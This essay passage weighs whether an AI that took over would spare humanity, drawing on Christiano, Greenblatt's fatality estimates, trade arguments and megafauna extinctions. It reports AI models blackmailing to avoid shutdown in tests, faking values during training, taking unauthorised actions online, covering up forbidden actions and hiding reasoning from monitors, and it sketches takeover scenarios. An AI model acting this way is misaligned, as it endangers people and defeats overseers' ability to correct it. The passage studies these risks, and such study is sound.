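Christiano expects that an AI might care a little about humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, spare people they mostly don't care about, or even respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The conservation of the European bison is an example of this partial concern. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, so that it could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it in many ways. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%. However, humans are his only example of minds that care about weaker creatures.

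### Strength and shape

"Caring a little" can mean several things, and some of them would not save anyone. Suppose an agent divides a fixed stock of resources, giving a share *a* to its own projects and a share *b* to a weaker party, with *a* + *b* = 1. A number *w* measures how much the agent cares about the weaker party.

One agent maximises *a* + *wb*, where *a* is what it has, *b* is what the weaker party has, and *w* is how much weight it gives to the weaker party's share. Each unit it takes from the weaker party adds 1 to this total and subtracts *w*. If *w* is less than 1, taking another unit always increases the total, so the agent takes everything.

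Another agent maximises log *a* + *w* log *b*. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so each extra unit matters less to this agent the more it already has. It stops taking when the value it gains from a little more equals the value it loses by leaving the weaker party with less, that is, when 1/*a* = *w*/*b*. Since the shares add to 1, the weaker party gets *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Weight on the weaker party (*w*) | Its share if the agent maximises *a* + *wb* | Its share if the agent maximises log *a* + *w* log *b* |
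|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 47.4% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 52.4% |

The shape of an agent's preference can matter as much as its strength. The first agent, with a weight of 0.9, cares about the weaker party almost as much as about its own projects, yet gives it nothing. The second gives it 0.1% of everything with a weight of only 0.001. That share is a million times what people would need even if sparing them took a billionth of everything.

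The second formula makes generosity look easier than it is. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this agent would never let the weaker party's share reach zero, no matter what it had to give up, and few real preferences are that absolute.

An agent might also care only whether people survive, not how much they have. It would then spare them if it valued their survival more than the resources it would give up by sparing them, and would give them nothing beyond that. This is closer to what Christiano has in mind, and it doesn't require the agent to value additional resources less as it gains more.

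How much an agent would give up to spare a weaker party depends on whether its concern grows with its resources. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI willing to devote a fixed share of its resources to people, as some donors give a tenth of their income, might give up that galaxy. An AI that values everyone alive as highly as a million stars would spare them if that meant giving up a few solar systems, but not if it meant giving up a galaxy.

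Concern can also take the form of a rule. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone. An AI with a firm rule against killing wouldn't weigh people against galaxies, just as someone who refuses to steal doesn't ask how much the goods are worth. The rule would keep protecting people only if the AI still followed it after becoming able to change its own values.

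### Something only loosely like people

Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. He means concern that would survive as the AI became far more capable and thought its values through. He and Yudkowsky give their reasons in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that has picked up some humanlike values is very different from one that has all human values at a low weight.

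In the formulas above, Christiano asks whether *w* is greater than zero, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that *b* would measure the welfare of actual people, since an AI could give real weight to something that only resembles that welfare.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way people care about nature. Given enough power, even committed conservationists might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that liked having people around might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death, or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and say they expect reality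 to be stranger.

Soares had made the same point in a 2023 parable, which the supplement reprints in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. In it, an AI burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy drives it acquired in training. The AI's values are complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch the shows.

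These examples show that concern can be misdirected, but they don't show how often it would be. People can object, which a parasite can't. An AI that gave any weight to what people want could ask them whether they would like to be edited, and most would refuse. The worst outcomes on the list come from an AI that never asks or doesn't care about the answer. Such an AI is possible, but a small mistake about what people want wouldn't be enough to produce one.

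Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares told Christiano he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans. But if it replaced people with an "optimized" imitation, he would say it had killed them, and most people would probably agree.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Christiano thinks sparing people would take few resources, but he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Besides war between AI systems, he worries that an AI too weak to take over safely might carry out threats to make people back down. Other AIs might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might dislike people. He considers all of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care at all and kills people for their resources.

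Ryan Greenblatt quantified the separate causes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 piece from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, and estimates that, on average, about half of the people alive would then die, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

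The largest part of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth that makes the Earth unlivable. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to prevent this. It might care about people itself, or others, such as aliens it expects to meet, might reward it for keeping people alive. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough (85% × 80%).

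He gives three reasons why it might not be enough. The AI may be impatient. If everything it wants loses 1% of its value with each month of delay, waiting a month loses ten million times as much as the billionth in Christiano's estimate. It may be racing other AI systems and unable to agree with them to slow down. Or it may never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might be too.

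Slight concern also does little to prevent the other causes of death. Greenblatt adds about 5 percentage points of extinction risk for killing during the takeover, and 4 for an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Keeping people alive would have to be one of the AI's main aims to prevent those deaths. Slight concern might not save the Earth either. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, which would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

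The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader who accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about actual people only if its makers had largely succeeded in aligning it, and that such an AI would be unlikely to take over. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that an AI has slight concern and that this is enough to spare people from about 70% to 12%.

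This reader has a point about the kind of AI that takes over, but assumes that the same training decides both whether an AI seizes power and whether it minds killing people. An AI could be willing to seize power and still mind killing people. Many human rulers have seized power illegally without wanting to kill most of their subjects, although they needed subjects to rule and an AI might not.

Greenblatt and Soares disagree about more than definitions. Greenblatt already counts people as dead if the AI rewires them into someone very different, or copies their minds into a computer in a way they would reject on reflection. He still thinks it more likely than not that some people would survive. He also thinks the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover should hardly change what anyone does now, since people would lose control of their future either way.

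### Why people do not trade with ants

A weaker party can also survive because it is useful. People who expect humanity to survive this way often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), an AI researcher, concluded in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this reply is wrong about why humans don't.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops or carrying glue into tiny cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People can kill the ants but can't force them to clean the floor.

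People can't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Even the simplest bargain would help both sides. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they wouldn't need to poison them. An AI could make such offers to people, and people could understand them.

Grace's argument removes one reason to expect people to be useless to AI, but she acknowledges another, which is that a sufficiently advanced AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. She points out that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might remain useful in some niches for a while. Even someone with no skills to sell can agree to move out of the way, though that offer has value only if moving people without their agreement is harder or more expensive for the AI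 than paying them to go.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of hay

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal parties. According to the theory of *comparative advantage*, both can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once.

Suppose a tractor can plough 10 acres a day or haul 100 loads, and a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 2 loads. The tractor is better at both jobs, but each acre the horse ploughs saves the tractor a tenth of a day, in which it can haul 10 more loads. If hauling a load earns 20 cents, the horse's day of ploughing is worth $2. A farmer who spends $1.50 a day on hay and stabling will keep the horse.

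Now suppose more farmers buy tractors and the price of hauling falls to 10 cents a load. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but a day of its work is worth only $1, which is less than a day's keep costs. As Yudkowsky points out, the standard calculation assumes that both parties go on existing. It doesn't establish that the horse's work will earn enough to feed it.

The same reasoning applies to people who work beside AI. An article on AI and comparative advantage from the economics website Econlib uses a radiologist as an example. An AI could read thousands of routine scans with the computing power it would need for one difficult judgement, so it makes sense to leave that judgement to the doctor. This protects people's work as long as computing power is scarce. But the article adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, and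 the doctor's advantage is worth less as computing power gets cheaper.

People kept using horses for work through a century of new machines. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but people still needed horses to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then an engine arrived that could do almost all of their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958.

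Even then the change was gradual. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long period in which farmers used both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors couldn't do every job. Someone in 1925 could have taken this as evidence that horses would always have work. People may likewise remain useful to AI for years and still become useless in the end.

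Most horses did not go to the glue factory that Yudkowsky writes of, at least at first. US farms lost about 314,000 horses and mules in 1940, and federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only about 19,000 of them. Many farmers were fond of their old animals and kept them after buying a tractor. That concern protected the horses they already had, but the population still collapsed, largely because farmers stopped breeding replacements.

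### When taking is cheaper than trading

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but a stronger party that can take what the weaker one has may gain even more by taking it. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas. Settlers could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but they could grow richer still by taking the land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land was. The two sides traded for centuries, and settlers took most of the land anyway.

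*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* draws the same conclusion about machines. If people already have guarantees that stop an AI from seizing their property, comparative advantage will lead it to trade with them. Without such guarantees, the chance to trade does not protect them, because the AI could do so much more with the same resources. In the essay's example, an AI would try to seize the resources even if it had only one chance in 50,000 of succeeding.

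That example leaves out the possible losses from a failed attempt. An AI that people could shut down, or that relied on their power stations and chip factories, would risk far more than it stood to gain. Trade therefore protects people best while they can still refuse it or punish a theft, and while their work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. Both conditions hold for today's AI systems. The first would no longer hold if an AI had seized all power, as Greenblatt assumes, and the second could fail without any seizure if machines became cheap enough.

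Guarding people after a takeover need not take many resources, though Soares thinks killing them would be easier. Another commenter on his post replied that several AI guards per person would use little compared with the food and energy that keep the person alive. If so, an AI secure enough to rob people would also have the resources to let them live, but it would do so only if it had some concern for them or a buyer who wanted them alive.

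## Where the comparison between early humans and AI breaks down

People can bargain with AI, which mammoths could not do with hunters. People are also better placed than the mammoths were in several other ways, though they may be worse placed in a few. The table lists the main differences and whether each one leaves people better or worse placed, before considering counterarguments.

| Difference | Early hunters and large animals | AI and people | Harm to people, compared with the extinctions |
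|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Hunters could not see a decline across a continent | A capable AI could | Less likely by accident |
| Design | The animals had no part in shaping people | People build and train AI | Less likely |
| Response | The animals could only flee, fight or grow wary | People can bargain, pass laws and refuse to build | Less likely |
| Dependence | Hunters with other food could do without any one prey | AI relies on supply chains that people run | Less likely for now |
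| Needs | Hunters wanted meat | AI needs energy, land and materials | Could go either way |
| Numbers | Many lost species lived in one region or on one island | More than 8 billion people live almost everywhere | Less likely |
| Speed | Most extinctions took centuries or millennia | Harm could come within years | More likely |
| Capability | Hunters had tools and language, and the animals had neither | People already have advanced technology | Depends on what made people dominant |

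### Foresight

Mammoth hunters could not have known how many mammoths were left, but an AI with satellite images and census figures would almost certainly detect that people were dying out. AI systems are therefore much less likely than the hunters to drive a species extinct by accident.

AI systems that understood their effects could still cause an extinction by choice, or foresee one and not bother to prevent it. The vaquita has kept declining long after scientists explained why, so understanding the harm protects a species only if those with the power to stop it want to.

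A capable AI may also fail to use the foresight it has, as Claude models did during the 2026 break-ins, when they explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain that case. The models ran without their safeguards against hacking in all these tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

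Foresight can also make an agent more dangerous. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI that wanted power would work against people's efforts to stop it. Early hunters fell between these cases because they ambushed animals, but no band tried to stop the mammoths from recovering. If an AI can foresee what its actions will do to people, their survival depends mostly on what it wants, and mammoth remains provide no evidence about that.

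### Design

People build and train AI, so they can influence an AI's goals, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans. Carlsmith has since announced, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a move to work on this by helping design Claude's character.

Steering an AI's development does not guarantee the intended result, though. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people still invented contraception. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering.

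Grace (2022) is more hopeful in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. People also learn many of their values from examples, and the values they end up with differ somewhat, but not catastrophically. An AI that learns from human examples may end up with values within that human range or close to it. Pessimists often imagine an AI whose values lack one ingredient, such as boredom, so it repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose, a mistake that image generators trained on large numbers of photographs almost never make.

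Grace allows for one serious exception. An AI might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. In that case its real values could be almost anything.

### What training has achieved so far

Anthropic has tested how well people can shape an AI's behaviour. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Those tests gave each model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

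Researchers first tried the obvious method, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave ethical reasons for its actions, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then got the same result from a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did best in a broader audit, whereas training on near copies of the test could improve the test score without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

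Less direct training also helped. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values.

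AI systems can now do some of the work of fixing flaws in AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. An AI that misleads people in a way nobody has thought to test for would be much harder to fix.

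Other evidence, some of it also from Anthropic, suggests that training often fails to carry over. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has had to investigate several cases of unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

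Checking the results of training is also getting harder. Researchers often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey and Kutasov's team do not really contradict each other, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fixes only the behaviour it targets. Even with their better methods, models that had learned the constitution still gave different answers when asked what they believed and what Claude believed, which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character. The important disagreement is over how widely the successes will generalise. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research observes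 that the debate over why training makes some traits more common still rests mainly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a way to measure the pressures involved.

The largest leap in generalization is from an assistant to an AI with great power. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares it to training a network on ordinary forks and then testing it on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem, and that their audits can't rule out every situation in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

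Design therefore makes harm less likely than the extinctions suggest, but nobody knows by how much. The experiments show that people can influence AI in a way that mammoths could not influence hunters. How an AI would behave if people could no longer correct it remains unknown, because nobody can safely run that test.

### Refusing, bargaining and making laws

People can also decide not to build an AI, or to build it more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI's improvement so that work on its risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, Lotz (2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

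The November essay also proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because people can change the odds. This is a good objection to inferring humanity's chances directly from the fate of the mammoths.

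It is less clear that people will use this power well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A company that slows down alone is also much like a band that stops hunting a shared herd, since its rivals can carry on. Laws could bind all the companies, but only if enough governments pass and enforce similar ones.

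The ability to talk doesn't guarantee safety either, as the European settlement of the Americas shows. People can bargain best before AI becomes very capable, and they may give up that advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expects strong pressure for a "handover", in which people let AI run the future, and thinks that once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative to a handover looks even worse in some way. If that is right, people could give up the power to refuse without being forced to.

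### How long AI will depend on people

In a 2023 *Noema* essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who all work in AI research, argued that AI could not cause human extinction in any of the three ways they say one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting or otherwise consuming too much, and changing the environment. They say AI does not compete with people for resources because people supply it with electricity, raw materials, chips and networks. They argue that a superintelligent AI would presumably see this and try to keep people alive.

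They accept that this could change. If machines did all the mining and shipping, built the power plants, chip factories and data centres, and laid the cables, an AI might decide that it no longer needed people. But they expect this to take a long time, partly because robots can't improve as fast as software, which people can copy instantly. Each major step would also give people a chance to intervene.

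An AI's dependence on people makes harm less likely at present, because an AI that wiped out the engineers who run its power stations would soon stop working. But hunters could drive their prey extinct once they had other food, which suggests that automation might end this protection by removing the AI's need for people. An AI able to plan ahead could also wait until it no longer needed people before doing anything they would resist, so years of peaceful cooperation would be weak evidence about how it would behave afterward.

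Richards and colleagues compare AI's need for people to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. But people clear forests all the time, because they don't need every plant. An AI might likewise need millions of technicians, miners and builders, and nobody else. The checkpoints protect people only if somebody is willing to stop at them, and a mining company that can replace its drivers with machines will usually consider the money it would save rather than the risk to humanity.

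### Meat, energy and land

Hunters wanted the animals themselves, so they followed them into valleys and forests. An AI that needed electricity and metal would not have that reason to look for people. It would have little to gain from a mountain village with no power station or mine. Moa also survived longest in mountain areas.

But hunger also has limits that a need for energy may not have. A person can eat only so much meat, and a band that has had enough can stop hunting for a while. An AI may always have a use for more computing power, unless its goal is one it can finish. Hunters also have a reason to spare some animals, so that they can hunt again later, but an AI that wants land has no such reason to spare the people who live on it, because it gains nothing from them.

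People's needs are most likely to clash with an AI's over land. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, so an AI that spread solar panels and factories without regard for people could starve them long before it had covered the planet. When they wrote their essay, Richards and colleagues considered AI's effect on the climate small compared with that of construction or transport, and noted that data centres do not build themselves. That is a fair reply as long as people decide what to build. If they stopped deciding, competition and incidental damage would be greater dangers to them than hunting. Whether that is better or worse for people depends on how many resources the AI would seek.

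### Numbers and speed

There were perhaps 58,000 moa when people reached New Zealand, and there are more than 8 billion people today. Those greater numbers are a real advantage, but on their own they delay extinction less than one might expect. If something killed people faster than they could replace themselves, so that their number fell by 5% a year, 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 450 years. A herd of 10,000 animals declining at the same rate would dwindle to one in about 180 years, so a population 800,000 times as large would last only two and a half times as long.

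People also breed slowly. Women average far fewer than one child a year, which by Johnson's measure puts people among the mammals that were most likely to die out.

Humans' geographic spread protects them better than their numbers do. People live in deserts, on small islands and in the Arctic, and a war or famine that emptied one continent would leave people on the others. Spread helps less against a danger that reaches everywhere at once, such as a drastic change in the atmosphere or an engineered disease. Most people would also be in trouble if trade and electricity failed, since few grow their own food. And an AI that wanted control rather than extinction might need to take over only the main governments, armies and factories.

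AI could drive humans extinct faster than early humans drove other species extinct. The fastest known extinctions they caused took decades, but fossil dates are too imprecise to reveal a collapse that took only a few years. The pace of past extinctions also reflects how fast people and their animals could spread and multiply.

An AI might have no such limits. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that computer chips can run about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and that optical signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve impulses. These figures compare components rather than whole minds, and an AI would still have to wait for concrete to set and ships to arrive. But it could plan far faster than a hunting band could, and copy itself far faster than the band could grow.

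The outcome depends on whether the weaker party can react in time. People can learn and change their laws much faster than mammoths could evolve a fear of hunters, but a major law often takes years, while new AI models now come out every few months. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer of 2026. A rapid danger would be easier to notice than the slow decline of a herd, but it would leave less time to respond.

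### Whether intelligence made people dominant

Richards and colleagues reject the assumption that makes the comparison worrying to many readers, which is that human power comes from intelligence. About 370 million years ago, in the Late Devonian, land plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues also deny that evolution is a contest for dominance, since species depend on one another in complicated ways and often cooperate.

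The plants show that a species can destroy others without being intelligent, as do the snakes of Guam and the rats of Big South Cape Island, although people brought both. But this doesn't mean intelligence is harmless. Critics of the essay add that most animals are too close to one another in intelligence for the difference to matter much, whereas people are so far ahead that the survival of almost every other large species now depends on what people do.

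The critics are right that the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals is unusual, but it isn't clear that intelligence alone explains people's effect on other species. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never came to control them, and many early islanders did little damage although they were as human as we are. Even now human control has limits, and cities struggle to get rid of rats. Carlsmith thinks groups, technology and culture may be a large part of the explanation, and warns that focusing on intelligence could mislead.

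AI systems train on a large part of what people have written, so they begin with much of the culture that took people thousands of years to build. This makes it less reassuring to compare a machine without tools or allies to a lone human in the wilderness. Carlsmith adds that artificial agents could also form groups and invent technology, and that people can edit and copy them far more easily than brains. A copy of a trained model has the original's knowledge from the start, without the roughly two decades a child needs to learn what an adult knows.

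People can also draw on accumulated human knowledge, which mammoths could not. Any AI that tried to take control would face opponents with armies, power stations and other AI systems. Its advantage would have to come from what it could add to human knowledge, and it would need factories, machines and probably human helpers to put that knowledge to use. Companies and governments already have far more power than any individual, but Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems might have neither restraint. How much stronger that would make it depends on engineering and politics, and cannot be estimated from the gap between hunters and mammoths.

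## How much the extinctions count as evidence

The differences between early hunters and AI matter more for some uses of the extinctions than for others. If one phone charger catches fire, we know that chargers can start fires. To learn how often this happens, we also have to count the chargers that never caught fire, and to learn why, we have to take the burnt one apart. Past extinctions can likewise be evidence that a capable agent *can* destroy a species without malice, that such agents *often* do, or of *how* it happens.

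An *existence proof* shows that something can happen. The moa already provide one, so the mammoth adds nothing on that point. A *base rate*, or how often something happens among comparable cases, is much harder to get because it also requires counting the newcomers that did little harm. Supporting a mechanism requires evidence of which features of the hunters and their prey led to the extinctions.

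### When a likeness supports an inference

Many properties that two things share are irrelevant to whether they are alike in some other way. John Stuart Mill was therefore wrong to think that two things sharing nine of ten known properties have a 90% chance of sharing any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with swans and lines. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

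Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. As *analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* explains, she separated *horizontal* relations, which hold between the two cases, from *vertical* relations, which hold between properties within one case. Here, the horizontal relation is that hunters and AI could both outclass their victims, and the vertical one is that outclassing the mammoths led to their extinction, if it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Hesse required observable similarities between the cases and a causal relation within the familiar one. She also ruled out an analogy if the cases were known to differ in anything essential to that relation. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by comparing it to a fluid, but by Hesse's test the comparison failed once they found that heat, unlike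 a fluid, is not conserved.

The encyclopedia calls these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because points attracted the electricity in his laboratory and lightning shared twelve other properties with it. He knew of no cause that connected those twelve properties with attraction to points, but his argument was still good. He ended it by calling for an experiment, but nobody can check an argument about an uncontrollable AI that way.

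Paul Bartha's 2010 account of argument by analogy begins with the vertical relation, the connection between the known features and the result in the familiar case. Anyone who argues by analogy must first explain that connection, then give some reason to think it could also hold in the new case. A difference between the cases is critical only if it affects something the explanation relied on.

The models of hunting explain the extinctions without reference to great intelligence. The extinctions support the claim that if something harms people faster than they can recover, doesn't need them and can't be stopped, they will die out whatever its motives. They provide no evidence that an AI will meet those conditions.

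On Bartha's approach, an AI's greater foresight is a critical difference if hunters wiped out the mammoths because they couldn't see the decline. It matters much less if competition between bands would have kept them hunting even if they had seen it.

Some differences strengthen an analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes and inferred that simple life might exist on Mars. The inference is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, even though the planet was probably warmer then and so less like Antarctica, because the microbes live in those lakes despite the cold. Similarly, if early hunters caused the extinctions, they did so despite being few and slow to multiply. An AI without those limits would be less like them but could be more dangerous.

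An analogy can show that an idea is worth taking seriously or estimate how probable it is. The extinctions work well for the first purpose, which requires only a plausible mechanism and no critical difference that rules it out. Two researchers have also tried to estimate a probability by using extinctions as a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to a new one to yield a starting estimate.

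### Steinhardt's study of catastrophes

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, looks for properties that AI shares with the causes of past disasters. Steinhardt first looked at disasters that killed people. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He estimated a 5% chance that such an event will kill at least 10% of the population in the next 25 years, based on how the frequency of these events falls with their severity.

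Steinhardt concluded that most extinctions have one of three causes: a natural disaster or change in climate, the arrival of a species that the victims have had no chance to adapt to and that doesn't depend on them, or the loss of habitat that either of these brings about. A new predator or disease usually needs other prey or another host to live on while it kills off the vulnerable species. He thought people were unusually dangerous because they could eat many foods, coordinate their hunting and use tools.

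AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, and people have not evolved alongside it. Steinhardt adds that it could learn to coordinate in groups far larger than the roughly 150 people that evolution prepared us for. However, he notes that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on the scale he studied. He expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% risk, but he presents this as a personal expectation and does not calculate it from the extinctions.

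This is a promising start by Bartha's standard, because Steinhardt asks what made past newcomers destructive before comparing AI with them. But his explanation requires that newcomers not depend on their victims, and AI still depends on humans. He also leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct. The closest study he found was about the victims, and it reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out.

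Steinhardt writes that around 34% of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about ten times the normal rate, but the 34% refers only to continental mammals weighing 10 kg or more, of which 168 out of 493 species disappeared. There are about 6,000 living mammal species, most of them small, so those 168 losses are about 3% of all mammals. The real total is higher, because small animals leave fewer fossils and the count omits many island species.

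The correction matters because Steinhardt puts the normal rate at one extinction per species every million years, or about 4% of species over 40,000 years. Known losses among mammals of all sizes were therefore no higher than his normal rate, while losses among the larger ones were more than eight times as high. The losses among larger mammals are still remarkable, and people are heavy enough to count among them. But the newcomers, if they were responsible, left the great majority of mammal species alive.

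### Freitas-Groff's base rates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the study is about AGI that surpasses them. One of its reference classes is the arrival of a species much more capable than those already present. Freitas-Groff collected 17 estimates of the share of other species that the newcomer eliminates.

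Four of the estimates are about people, and most of the rest come from dividing those four. Chimpanzees, gorillas and monkeys are also intelligent, but as far as he knows, none has driven another species extinct. He therefore spread the losses over all great apes (eight species in four genera) or all primates (about 450 species in 72 genera).

| Losses | People alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
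|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.076% |
| Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |

The third row gives the same 34% that Steinhardt used, but with the correct label. The remaining estimates are for mammals that people brought to new places. Each predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no effect, which is why the range starts at zero.

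Freitas-Groff then estimated how much damage an AI could do in 50 years, given that people took tens of thousands of years to cause the extinctions. He gave equal weight to two assumptions. The first is that AI works no faster than a biological species, so the human cases imply roughly no extinctions in 50 years. The second is that damage depends on the amount of computation, and that an AI could do as much computation in 50 years as all the people who lived up to the time of the extinctions. The weighting has a large effect on the result, and we can't determine it from the extinctions.

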